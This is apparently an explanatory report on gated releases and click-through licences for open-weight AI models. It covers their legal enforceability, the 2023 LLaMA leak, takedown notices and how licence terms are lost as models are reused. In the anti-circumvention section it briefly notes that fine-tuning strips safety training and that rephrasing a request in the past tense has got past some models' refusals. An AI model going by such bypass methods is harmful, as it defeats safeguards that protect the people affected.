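Some medical researchers ask downloaders for a credential they can check. Stanford's Shah Lab does this for *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, a small model that represents a patient's history as a sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and other coded events. The lab trained it on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, with identifying details removed.

Applicants must take a course on research with human data, offered by the CITI Program, a provider of research ethics training, and supply the link that verifies their certificate. The lab bases this on the process at PhysioNet, a site that shares medical research data. Applicants must also accept a health data licence and promise not to use the model in experiments that harm human subjects.

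The link lets the lab look outside the application to confirm that the certificate is genuine and covers the right course. To confirm that the certificate belongs to the applicant, the lab also has to compare the name on it with the applicant's other details. Even a perfect match shows only that the applicant completed the training, so the lab still has to rely on their promise about how they will use the model.

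Hugging Face leaves this checking to the lab. In the settings for *chexbench*, a medical dataset with the same requirement, the field for the CITI link is an ordinary text box. With automatic approval, an applicant could type anything there and get the files. The check works only if the author chooses manual approval and a person or program follows the link.

*chexbench* also has a tick box for each of four data use agreements. A tick shows that the user accepted an agreement on this form, but not that they obtained the original data properly.

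Both projects take their promise not to harm human subjects word for word from the sample sentence in Hugging Face's documentation, and *chexbench* still refers to "the model", although it is a dataset. This suggests that the authors put more thought into the certificate, though it doesn't make the promise worthless.

This kind of checking suits a small audience. The Stanford model's page showed two downloads in the previous month, few enough for one researcher to check every certificate by hand. Meta would need a large staff or an automated system to do the same for Llama.

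### How common is gating?

The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

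The logs don't record which models have gates, so the team took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models appeared in more than one week, the final list had 2,875 models, which accounted for almost half of all downloads. Four paid annotators with a background in computer science checked whether each model had a gate and what users had to do to pass it.

In 2025, gated models received only about 3.6% of downloads, even though Llama and some other well-known models are gated. Models that only required users to accept conditions received 2.4%, and those that also required further information received 1.2%.

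Longpre and colleagues write that gating is "on the rise", but their yearly figures are less clear. The share of downloads that went to models with acceptance-only gates was:

| Period | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 2.4% |

The share fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. But the paper reports that it rose by a factor of 1.2, because it compares 2025 with all the earlier years combined, and some of those years had almost no gated downloads, which brings the combined figure down to about 2%. By the same comparison, the share for gates that require information rose by a factor of 1.7, from roughly 0.7% to 1.2%.

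Both increases are real, but they are changes since the early 2020s and don't show that gating was still growing in 2025. Acceptance-only gates alone accounted for 3.3% of downloads in 2024, so the combined share for both kinds of gate can have grown by no more than about 0.3 percentage points by 2025, and it may have shrunk. The paper reports that the differences are statistically significant, but with this many downloads even a very small difference would be.

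The annotators also seem to have recorded each model's gate once, not year by year. If so, the 2024 figure is the share of that year's downloads that went to models that were gated when the annotators checked. A fall in 2025 could then mean that people had switched to ungated models, even if no author had removed a gate.

The 3.6% covers only the most popular models on the site. A specialist model like Stanford's, with two downloads in a month, would almost certainly not be among them. Gates could be much more common among medical models, or research models in general, without affecting that figure. Downloads of an ungated copy of a gated model would also count as ungated.

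### A record, a contact list and a delay

Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends that organisations use access requests if they need, for licensing or privacy reasons, to track who uses a model or dataset. Tracking users is roughly what most gates do. The author can download a report with each applicant's username, profile name and email address, and the status and time of the request. Newer reports also include the time of the decision.

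The report of access requests is useful evidence in a dispute over whether someone accepted the terms, but it doesn't show whether an approved user downloaded the model. The fields that Hugging Face lists for the report also don't include the wording of the terms, so an author who changes the terms should keep dated copies.

The email addresses also let a developer who finds a serious fault in a model write to everyone who requested it, which isn't possible with an anonymous download. In the earlier example of a medical model that leaves drug allergies out of its summaries, a warning could reach the hospital's engineer the same day. It would miss anyone who got the files from a colleague or another site, and it might not reach the engineer if they have since changed jobs.

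Gated downloads differ most in how long they delay access. Automatic approval takes seconds, while Meta told Llama 2 applicants to expect one or two days. Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon* (2026) told participants that they could immediately use a dataset requiring only a Hugging Face account, but should allow several business days for data requiring CITI training and PhysioNet's approval. A wait of days may lead a student with a deadline to choose another model.

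A wait like this gives the reviewer time to look at an application and deters people who are only curious. It gives defenders much less of a head start than a staged release does, because each applicant's wait begins when they apply. An attacker who applies on the first day with a believable name and employer could have the weights by the end of the week.

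## Are click-through terms legally enforceable?

Someone who clicks "I accept" before downloading a model has probably made a binding contract with the developer, at least in the United States. A court is much less certain to enforce every term in that contract, and a person who gets the same files from somebody else may not have agreed to any terms.

Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. When Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, published *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms. They doubt that most such suits would succeed.

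### The terms of the Llama 4 licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, change and redistribute the models for free, with some conditions. Like the Llama 3.1 licence, it excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta permits them. The count includes affiliates' users and covers only the calendar month before the release, so a company that passes 700 million a year later can keep using the models. Meta introduced this threshold with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals.

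Anyone who redistributes Llama's weights must include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Anyone who builds a product on them must also display the words "Built with Llama". A developer who trains a different model on Llama's outputs and releases it must start that model's name with "Llama". The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences didn't allow this kind of training. Meta began to permit it with Llama 3.1, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

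The licence incorporates a separate list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews, impersonating people without their consent and presenting the model's outputs as human work. It also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In Meta's example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid. The company could use it for work unrelated to running the grid.

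The policy also withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. Meta reads this exclusion narrowly, so an American company may have its Berlin staff build a product with the model and sell that product across the EU. A start-up based in Berlin may not build the same product, although its employees could use the American one.

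### Other model licences

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, limit how people may use a model. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both have one. The original Stable Diffusion licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids harassment and spreading false information in order to harm others.

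RAILs and Google's Gemma terms are stricter than Meta's licence about redistribution. They require anyone who passes on the model to make the use restrictions an enforceable part of their agreement with the recipient, while Meta asks only that the recipient get a copy of the licence. Google lists Gemma's forbidden uses in a separate policy. Users should check which licence comes with the release they want.

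Most of the popular models on Hugging Face have no acceptable use policy, meaning a list of forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026 and found such a policy for 106 of them (21.2%). A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, covered 61.4%.

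Some developers combine a permissive licence with a use policy, and Chae and colleagues argue that the two conflict. A licence as broad as Apache 2.0 leaves little room for a document that forbids some uses. Apertus 1.5 has this problem. Clicking through its gate might create a separate promise to follow the use policy, but a user who broke that promise could point to the Apache licence as permission. Alibaba's arrangement for its Qwen models is even weaker because the models' pages and licences don't mention the company's published usage policy, so many users presumably never see it.

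### How a click makes a contract

A contract requires agreement, and American courts will infer agreement from a click if the user had reasonable notice of the terms. Henderson and Lemley describe three common arrangements:

- Clickwrap: the user has to click to accept the terms before going further. Courts generally enforce these.
- Browsewrap: the terms are somewhere on the site, and the owner claims that visitors accept them by using it. Courts generally don't enforce these, because a visitor may never learn that the terms exist.
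- Sign-in wrap: a notice near a sign-in button tells users that by continuing they accept the terms. Whether a court enforces these depends largely on how easy the notice is to see.

In 2024, Meta lost a case about what its terms of use covered. It had sued Bright Data for breaking them by collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could see those posts without logging in or having an account.

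A gated download is clickwrap, the strongest of the three kinds of online agreement. Under Meta's licence, "using or distributing" any part of Llama also counts as acceptance. For someone who never clicked, this works more like browsewrap, so Meta would need to show that the person had reason to know about the licence.

Courts enforce clickwrap even though hardly anyone reads it. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) surveyed 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. About half of the terms required users to take disputes to private arbitration, and most let the provider change them at any time. By contrast, the Llama 4 licence sends disputes to the courts of California and has no clause allowing Meta to change it later. However, the use policy is on a separate web page, and if Meta edited that page, Meta and the user could disagree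 about which version the user had accepted.

A valid contract can still contain terms that a court won't enforce. This matters more to a developer that has only the contract to rely on.

### Copyright in weights

Ordinary software licences get much of their force from copyright. The owner permits copying on conditions, and a user who breaks them loses that permission and infringes the copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software licence as conditions of this kind. The owner can also sue people who never accepted the licence, because copyright applies to everyone.

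No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights, but Henderson and Lemley argue that it probably doesn't, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. Second, copyright excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

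A developer could reply that courts protect compiled software, although no human writes its ones and zeros. But a compiler only translates code a programmer wrote, whereas training doesn't translate anything the engineers wrote. That seems a good answer for a large model trained mostly on internet text. The developer's case might be stronger for a small model fine-tuned entirely on examples its own staff wrote, since more of the result would come from human choices.

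The developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. This is risky because most developers don't own that data. Many are also defending lawsuits from authors and publishers, who could cite this claim as an admission that the models contain copies of their work.

The code that runs the model is easier to protect, and Meta's licence covers it along with the weights. But a user can avoid the developer's code by loading the weights with other software.

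EU law, unlike US law, has a separate right for databases. Under the Database Directive of 1996, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if making the database took no creativity. This right could well cover a carefully assembled training dataset, but it fits weights badly. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's highest court has also held that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, doesn't count. The right belongs only to makers who are from the EU or have a sufficient business base there.

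Trade secret law can protect purely functional information, but only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that gives the weights to anyone who clicks to accept the terms hasn't done so. Trade secrecy is more useful for weights that a developer keeps to itself or gives to a few partners under a duty of confidence.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

A developer without copyright can still rely on the user's contractual promise. In *Shadow Derivatives* (2026), Mark McCabe, a former chief intellectual property counsel at the technology services company Genpact, explains that a court can enforce an agreement about access and use without deciding whether anyone owns the material. He shows how AI vendors use service contracts to keep exclusive control of what their models learn from customers, even though copyright gives them no rights in it. Those vendors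 also keep the weights on their own servers, a safeguard that a developer gives up by offering a download.

In the United States, federal copyright law can pre-empt contract terms. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Congress deliberately left some things, such as facts and methods, free for anyone to copy. A company that could restrict copying them with a standard form would in effect be writing its own copyright law. Pre-emption can therefore apply even to material that has no copyright.

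American courts disagree about how far this goes:

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to enforce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | A ban on commercial use of a database, in terms that came with the software | Enforced, because a contract binds only the people who make it |
| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | A lyrics site's ban on copying its transcriptions | Pre-empted, because the site was claiming control over copying |
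| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | A social network's ban on collecting and selling public posts | Pre-empted, because the terms conflicted with the aims of copyright law |

In the X case, Judge William Alsup objected to standard terms that the company imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and distinguished them from a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated. Click-through model licences resemble the standard terms more than the negotiated contract.

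Meta's choice of California matters because the X decision came from a federal court there, though it doesn't bind other judges. Henderson and Lemley say the appeals court for the region has "perhaps" moved away from the approach in *ProCD*. Meta therefore can't count on a court treating its licence as an ordinary contract.

Enforceability probably varies by term. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training rival models are the most likely to fail. Such bans restrict the reuse of material the developer probably doesn't own, and they suppress competition. They also look hypocritical, because developers claim a right to train on other people's work. Rules about naming and redistribution could fail too, since they directly concern copies and derivatives. A ban on commercial use is more likely to be enforced in some courts, which might treat it as similar to a demand for payment.

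Bans on harmful uses have the best chance of being upheld, especially if they are specific. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects people's privacy and reputation and has little to do with who may copy the model. If this is right, a court might strike out the terms that protect a developer's business and keep the ones that protect the public. The developer would then have less reason to sue, because a company is more likely to pay to sue a competitor than a stranger who writes fake reviews.

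McCabe proposes that courts ask whether a contract of this kind gives one side exclusive control over something that intellectual property law leaves free, whether the other side could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would undermine the limits of copyright. Meta's ban on fake reviews does well on this test because users can read it before they download, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying or studying the weights. The old ban on using Llama to train other models would do worse because it kept useful knowledge under Meta's control.

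### People who never accepted

Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has made no promise to the original developer.

The law sometimes lets restrictions on property bind later owners, as with land and occasionally with a copy of a program. The two authors doubt that courts would extend this to AI, because there is probably no property for the restrictions to attach to.

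A developer's best option is to have each redistributor present the terms to the next user, so that everyone who receives the model has to click to accept them. The stronger redistribution clauses in RAILs and the Gemma terms are useful for this reason. But if one redistributor leaves out the terms, everyone who gets the model from them does so without agreeing to the terms.

### Anti-circumvention and hacking laws

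US law offers developers two other possible claims, and neither helps much once the user has the files.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. If the weights have no copyright, the Act has little to protect. A developer might argue that the model contains some copyrighted text and that its safety training is a lock, which users break when they fine-tune the model to answer harmful requests. The US Copyright Office said in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards in this way isn't circumvention. Such safeguards are also weak locks. Researchers have got past some models' refusals just by putting the request in the past tense.

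The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer doesn't violate the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. So a user who passes through a gate honestly and later breaks the use policy hasn't violated it. Someone who got past the gate with a stolen access token would be in a much worse legal position, since courts are used to dealing with people who bypass a login.

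### Proving a loss

Damages usually compensate for a loss, so a developer who proves a breach of contract still has to show what the breach cost it. Meta charges nothing for Llama, and if someone uses the model to write fake reviews, the direct losses fall on honest businesses and their customers. Meta's reputation might suffer, but that harm would be hard to value.

Meta could instead ask a court to order the user to stop. Its licence also contains an indemnity, which requires users to cover claims that other people bring against Meta over the users' use of the model. If a victim of the fake reviews sued Meta, the company would have a definite sum to recover from the user. But Meta could recover only what the user can pay, and the indemnity doesn't apply if the victims never sue Meta.

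### The record of enforcement

Developers have had clear opportunities to sue. The licences for Stable Diffusion forbid harassment, but people have openly used versions of the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley found no case of a developer suing over this kind of use. McCabe, writing in 2026, likewise says courts have not yet examined the terms that allocate value in business AI contracts. Both accounts might miss private settlements.

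Developers have also used takedown notices and account bans. In 2023 Meta sent DMCA takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model, but eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. OpenAI had an easier time when a developer used its hosted model to imitate Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, because it could ban the developer's account without going to court.

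Cost doesn't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that suing could backfire. Developers trained their models on websites whose terms often forbid automated copying. A ruling that strengthened online terms could help those websites sue the developers, while a defeat could expand pre-emption and weaken everyone's terms.

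Public authorities can sue over the misuse of a model without relying on its licence. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual sexual images. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a licence.

### The case for terms that nobody takes to court

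Click-through terms can change what people do even if nobody sues. A company may follow a licence that may be unenforceable because it would rather not pay for a court case, even one it expects to win. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that individuals also tend to feel they should keep a contract even where the law wouldn't enforce it, and add that machine-learning researchers take such terms seriously.

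This deterrent effect is real, but it is strongest on people who were likely to behave well anyway. It can also stop useful work. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers who do so to test them. Newman and Sawicki argue for penalising companies that use unenforceable terms, because those terms still deter people. They are mainly worried about clauses that take away users' legal rights, so their proposal applies less well to a term that bans fraud.

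The case for RAILs comes largely from Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and their co-authors, who proposed behavioural-use licensing in 2022. They wanted to let developers share models widely while forbidding particular harmful uses. In a 2024 paper, McDuff, Contractor and others called for standard clauses that developers could adapt to fields such as healthcare. Standard wording would help users understand what they may do when they combine several models. It could also help in court, because a precise ban is more likely to survive a challenge than a vague one.

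Chae and colleagues similarly propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching an acceptable use policy, so that the licence and the policy no longer contradict each other. This would fix a drafting problem, but it wouldn't give developers a copyright they don't have or bind people who never accepted the licence.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. A statute applies to everyone and goes through a political process instead of a company's legal department. They acknowledge that a developer can use private terms to forbid some hate speech and disinformation that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning.

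The two approaches can also work together. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain systems to include hidden markers in generated content and to require their licensees to keep the marking function. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers relying too much on licence terms. But the Act also orders the licensee to stop using the system after revocation. Because that duty comes from the statute, it should bind the licensee even if the contract doesn't.

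### An example: two companies and one set of weights

Suppose a small software company, A, clicks to accept the Llama 4 licence and then offers a copy of the weights on its own website. A marketing agency, B, downloads that copy and uses it to write thousands of fake hotel reviews, which Meta's policy forbids. Meta has four possible claims under US law:

| Claim | When it could succeed | What Meta could ask for |
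|---|---|---|
| Against A, for redistributing the weights without the licence or copyright notice | A left them out | An end to A's licence, deletion of A's copy, and damages for any loss it can prove |
| Against A, for facilitating fake reviews | A knew what B was planning and helped | The same, and a court order to stop helping |
| Against B, for breach of contract | B accepted the licence | A court order to stop, deletion of B's copy, and damages for any loss it can prove |
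| Against B, for copyright infringement | A court decides that weights have copyright and that B's use fell outside the licence | A court order and damages, even if B never accepted the licence |

If A included the licence and the notice and didn't know about B's plans, it has probably complied with the agreement. The licence allows redistribution and doesn't make A responsible for everything the next user does.

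Meta's contract claim against B depends on what B saw. If A's website made visitors click to accept Meta's licence, B is in much the same position as A. If the licence was just a text file in the download, Meta would have to argue that B accepted it by using the model, and B would answer that nobody had pointed it out. If A removed the licence altogether, Meta has almost no contract claim against B. Meta can still sue A for leaving the licence out, but it would struggle to show that the omission caused the fake reviews or cost Meta any money.

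A RAIL or the Gemma terms would have required A to put the use restrictions into its own agreement with B. A could then sue B, but it would have little reason to spend money doing so.

The hotels and the consumer protection authorities have a simpler case. They could sue B without relying on the licence, because fake reviews can break laws against deceptive business practices whatever software the agency used.

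## What happens to the restrictions once the files are copied?

A copy of a model works as well as the original, but the restrictions on the original often don't come with it. Someone may post gated files elsewhere, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Others openly build on a model and give the result a looser licence, or none at all. The developer can ask websites to remove copies and can sometimes show that a file descends from its own, but it can't get the files back.

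### The LLaMA leak

Meta offered LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the model's leak, people at research institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations could request the weights if they agreed to a noncommercial licence. Meta decided each request individually.

A week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone used Meta's own GitHub page to suggest adding a link to the leaked files. The weights circulated on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

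People soon ran LLaMA on equipment they already owned. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the same version into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, the gate wouldn't have prevented this use even without the leak.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

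In June 2023 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. In their letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own systems. Either would have prevented this leak, but the senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research and testing that closed systems don't readily support.

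### Takedown notices

On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice accusing a project of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it (Meta, 2023). The company had looked at a sample of the project's forks, which are copies made by other users, and believed that most or all of them infringed Meta's rights too. GitHub then applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

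A single notice could cover hundreds of copies because GitHub records which projects are forks of which. Nobody has a similar record for files on BitTorrent. The notice relied on copyright, which may not protect weights at all, but GitHub didn't need a court to settle that question before acting.

Users can contest a takedown notice under US copyright law, but they have to identify themselves. Gorwa and Veale (2024) point out in *Moderating model marketplaces* that an anonymous user may not want to take that risk. Platforms can also make mistakes. In 2020 GitHub removed a popular video-downloading tool after a complaint from the recording industry, then restored it on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar claims.

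Legal notices can work against people who are easy to identify. In 2026 the software project Heretic took down all its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

### Meta's later releases

After the leak, Meta made its models more open instead of strengthening the gate. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and its FAQ now describes the Llama models as "broadly available" from its own website and many hosting companies. The leak may have made this decision easier, since gated release, the best-known alternative to openness, had just failed in public. But the senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta might well have opened them anyway.

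The policy has since changed twice. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) described this as even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that in August the company announced a renewed focus on open weights and promised to open a version of Muse Spark within weeks. On the same day Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. In October it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

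With Muse Spark, Meta went from hosting a model to publishing weights, without first giving the files to a limited group and hoping they would stay private. Muse Glimmer also has fewer restrictions that copying could undermine. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0.

### From model to application

Most files are copied without a leak, because the licence allows copying on certain conditions. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether those conditions carry over when files are reused. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face, to a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub that uses the model. The researchers found the applications by searching GitHub for code that loads a particular model, then compared the licence labels at each step.

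The study puts licences written for AI, such as RAILs and the Llama licences, in a separate category. When a model had one of these licences and the application's licence was known, the application's licence was in the same category only 4.2% of the time and was permissive 77.9% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts use, and of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had dropped that licence label.

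Permissive licences, which ask for little, survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Every category with stronger obligations survived in fewer than 7%. Copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on a work to share the result under the same terms, survived from dataset to model in only 0.9% of cases, but from model to application in 39.0%. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software developers have used copyleft for decades and have tools that check for it. No comparable tool warns a developer that a model's licence forbids surveillance, so some of the loss may occur more because developers don't know about the restrictions than because they choose to ignore them.

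Restrictions on a dataset can also disappear when a model is built from it. The popular text-analysis model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications on GitHub use, is labelled Apache 2.0. Of the 21 datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms, but the model's label shows none of this. Overall, 62.3% of the chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence.

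### How much the 4.2% figure shows

The researchers compared labels, not the full legal texts. A missing label means that a record was lost, but it doesn't prove that anybody used the model for something forbidden. For example, an application that dropped StarCoder's label might only complete lines of code.

An application's licence normally covers only its own code. A developer can put an MIT licence on a program that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face without claiming that StarCoder itself has an MIT licence. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers may not realise that integrating a model creates a derivative work, but that legal point is open to argument when the program contains no weights. Because the researchers searched for code that loads models, their sample probably includes many such programs. People who run one still have to get the weights, usually from the model's own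 page, where they can see the original licence. Leaving out the model's licence matters more if the developer packages the weights with the program or runs it as an online service, because users then have no reason to visit that page.

The sample is also limited to models that declare their training data, which only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. Their developers could be more or less careful about licences than average. The percentages count chains, and there are almost ten chains per application, so an application whose model lists 20 datasets can count 20 times as much as one whose model lists a single dataset.

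These problems make 4.2% a poor estimate of how often people respect a licence. It is better evidence of how rarely someone reading an application's licence would learn that its model has restrictions.

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to add contracts or gated access, but they didn't test whether either one helps. StarCoder gives some reason to doubt it. Gorwa and Veale reproduce the dialogue box that asked its users to accept the licence and share their contact details, so the model had a gate by 2023. The gate recorded who had accepted the terms but didn't make them pass the terms on, and nearly all the applications in the sample dropped the label.

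### From one model to the next

Licences survive more often when people publish a new version of a model on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models there and could compare a model's licence with its parent's in 320,065 cases. The licence had changed in about 48,000 of them (14.98%).

That leaves 85% with the same licence, much more than 4.2%. But many of these models had few restrictions to lose, since Apache 2.0 and MIT account for over 60% of the licences that people report on the site.

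The licence changes mostly went in one direction. The team ranked the licences in the order that best explained the changes, and 84% of them went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. Google's Gemma licence came first, with several Llama and RAIL licences close behind and Apache 2.0 further down. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither contains the use restrictions that Google requires redistributors to pass on, so many of the new labels probably break Google's terms.

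Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain part of it. The documentation for a derived model was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Someone who doesn't write their own documentation may not have thought much about the licence either. Shorter documentation also has less room for the original developer's warnings about the model's weaknesses.

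### Permissive labels without the licence

A dataset or model can keep its permissive label even when nobody has met the licence's conditions. MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models.

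Only 3.2% of the models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub, so most of these developers followed the rules for their own software but few model uploaders did. On Hugging Face a licence is often just a tag on the model's page, which is easy to choose from a list and mistake for the licence itself.

Even when a model came with the right documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. A program that only loads the model from another site may not have to include the notice, so this figure has the same weakness as the StarCoder result.

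The audit warns that reuse without the required text may fall outside the licence and become ordinary copyright infringement. This is a real concern for datasets and code, but for weights it depends on whether copyright covers them. A developer who attaches a long list of forbidden uses has reason to doubt that the list will be passed on with the files, since people often fail to copy even a short, well-known text that is easy to include.

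### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's use policy forbids military uses of Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model to answer questions on military subjects. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. Özcan and colleagues, who describe the military use as alleged, cite the case as an example of how hard it is to enforce a licence on open weights.

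The case became public because the researchers had written papers about their work. Meta could not have discovered it by monitoring the model, since the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded copy, according to its FAQ. A military laboratory that published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed.

Once Meta knew, it had few good options. A lawsuit against a foreign military institute would be slow and unlikely to recover anything, and blocking the researchers' accounts would not stop them from using the copies they already had. The policy did let Meta say that it had not approved the work. Meta also considers exceptions case by case, and the FAQ invites government agencies and others with a prohibited use to ask for permission. The policy therefore gives Meta some control, but mostly over organisations that want its approval.

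### What a hosting platform can do

A site that hosts models has some power that the original developer lacks. It can remove a file, restrict who may download it or close an uploader's account without showing that the uploader accepted the developer's terms, because the uploader has agreed to the site's own rules.

Hugging Face had few rules for restricting access to models in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notorious 4chan board. Kilcher had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. The company's chief executive first proposed leaving the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let people try it or deploy it with one click. The staff later blocked access completely. A platform can make a model less convenient to use without removing it, which may be enough to deter casual users.

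Hugging Face's 2023 content policy restricts anything that violates "an applicable License". Gorwa and Veale describe a case from 2023 in which the company took down a user's model that apparently produced audio of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing. The model was based on a voice-conversion project whose licence banned "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face staff cited that clause.

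The company at first hid who had asked for the removal. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, it revealed part of the request and said it came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had also been official pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from China in 2021, based on Chinese law instead of a licence, and it apparently declined to remove the projects worldwide.

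Hugging Face enforced the clause on its own site without waiting for a court to decide whether it was valid. That speed is useful when a model exists to harass someone. But Hugging Face lets authors choose any licence, including one they wrote themselves, and a ban on "political activities" could cover a great deal of legitimate satire. To enforce such a ban, a host has to decide what counts as political, whereas in an ordinary copyright dispute it mostly has to ask whether the uploader had permission to copy a work. A platform that enforces use restrictions should at least say which ones it enforces, publish the requests it receives and let uploaders appeal.

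Platforms could also help people comply with licences. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of a model's datasets and parent models beside the model's own licence, and to warn users when they conflict. Standard formats for recording this information already exist, but nothing fills them in automatically. Warnings would do little about deliberate misuse, but they could help the many developers who don't know which licence terms they have inherited.

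Tse and colleagues go further and call distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models "the main remaining levers" once a developer has released weights. They propose that these platforms and companies take on identity checks and usage monitoring. A platform can monitor usage when it runs the model for its users, but if it only provides the file, neither the platform nor the developer can see how the model is used after download.

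### Watermarks and provenance tests

A developer has to recognise a copy before asking a platform to remove it. Exact copies are easy to identify by comparing the files, but derivatives are harder because fine-tuning or compression changes the weights. The uploader may also have changed the name and deleted the documentation.

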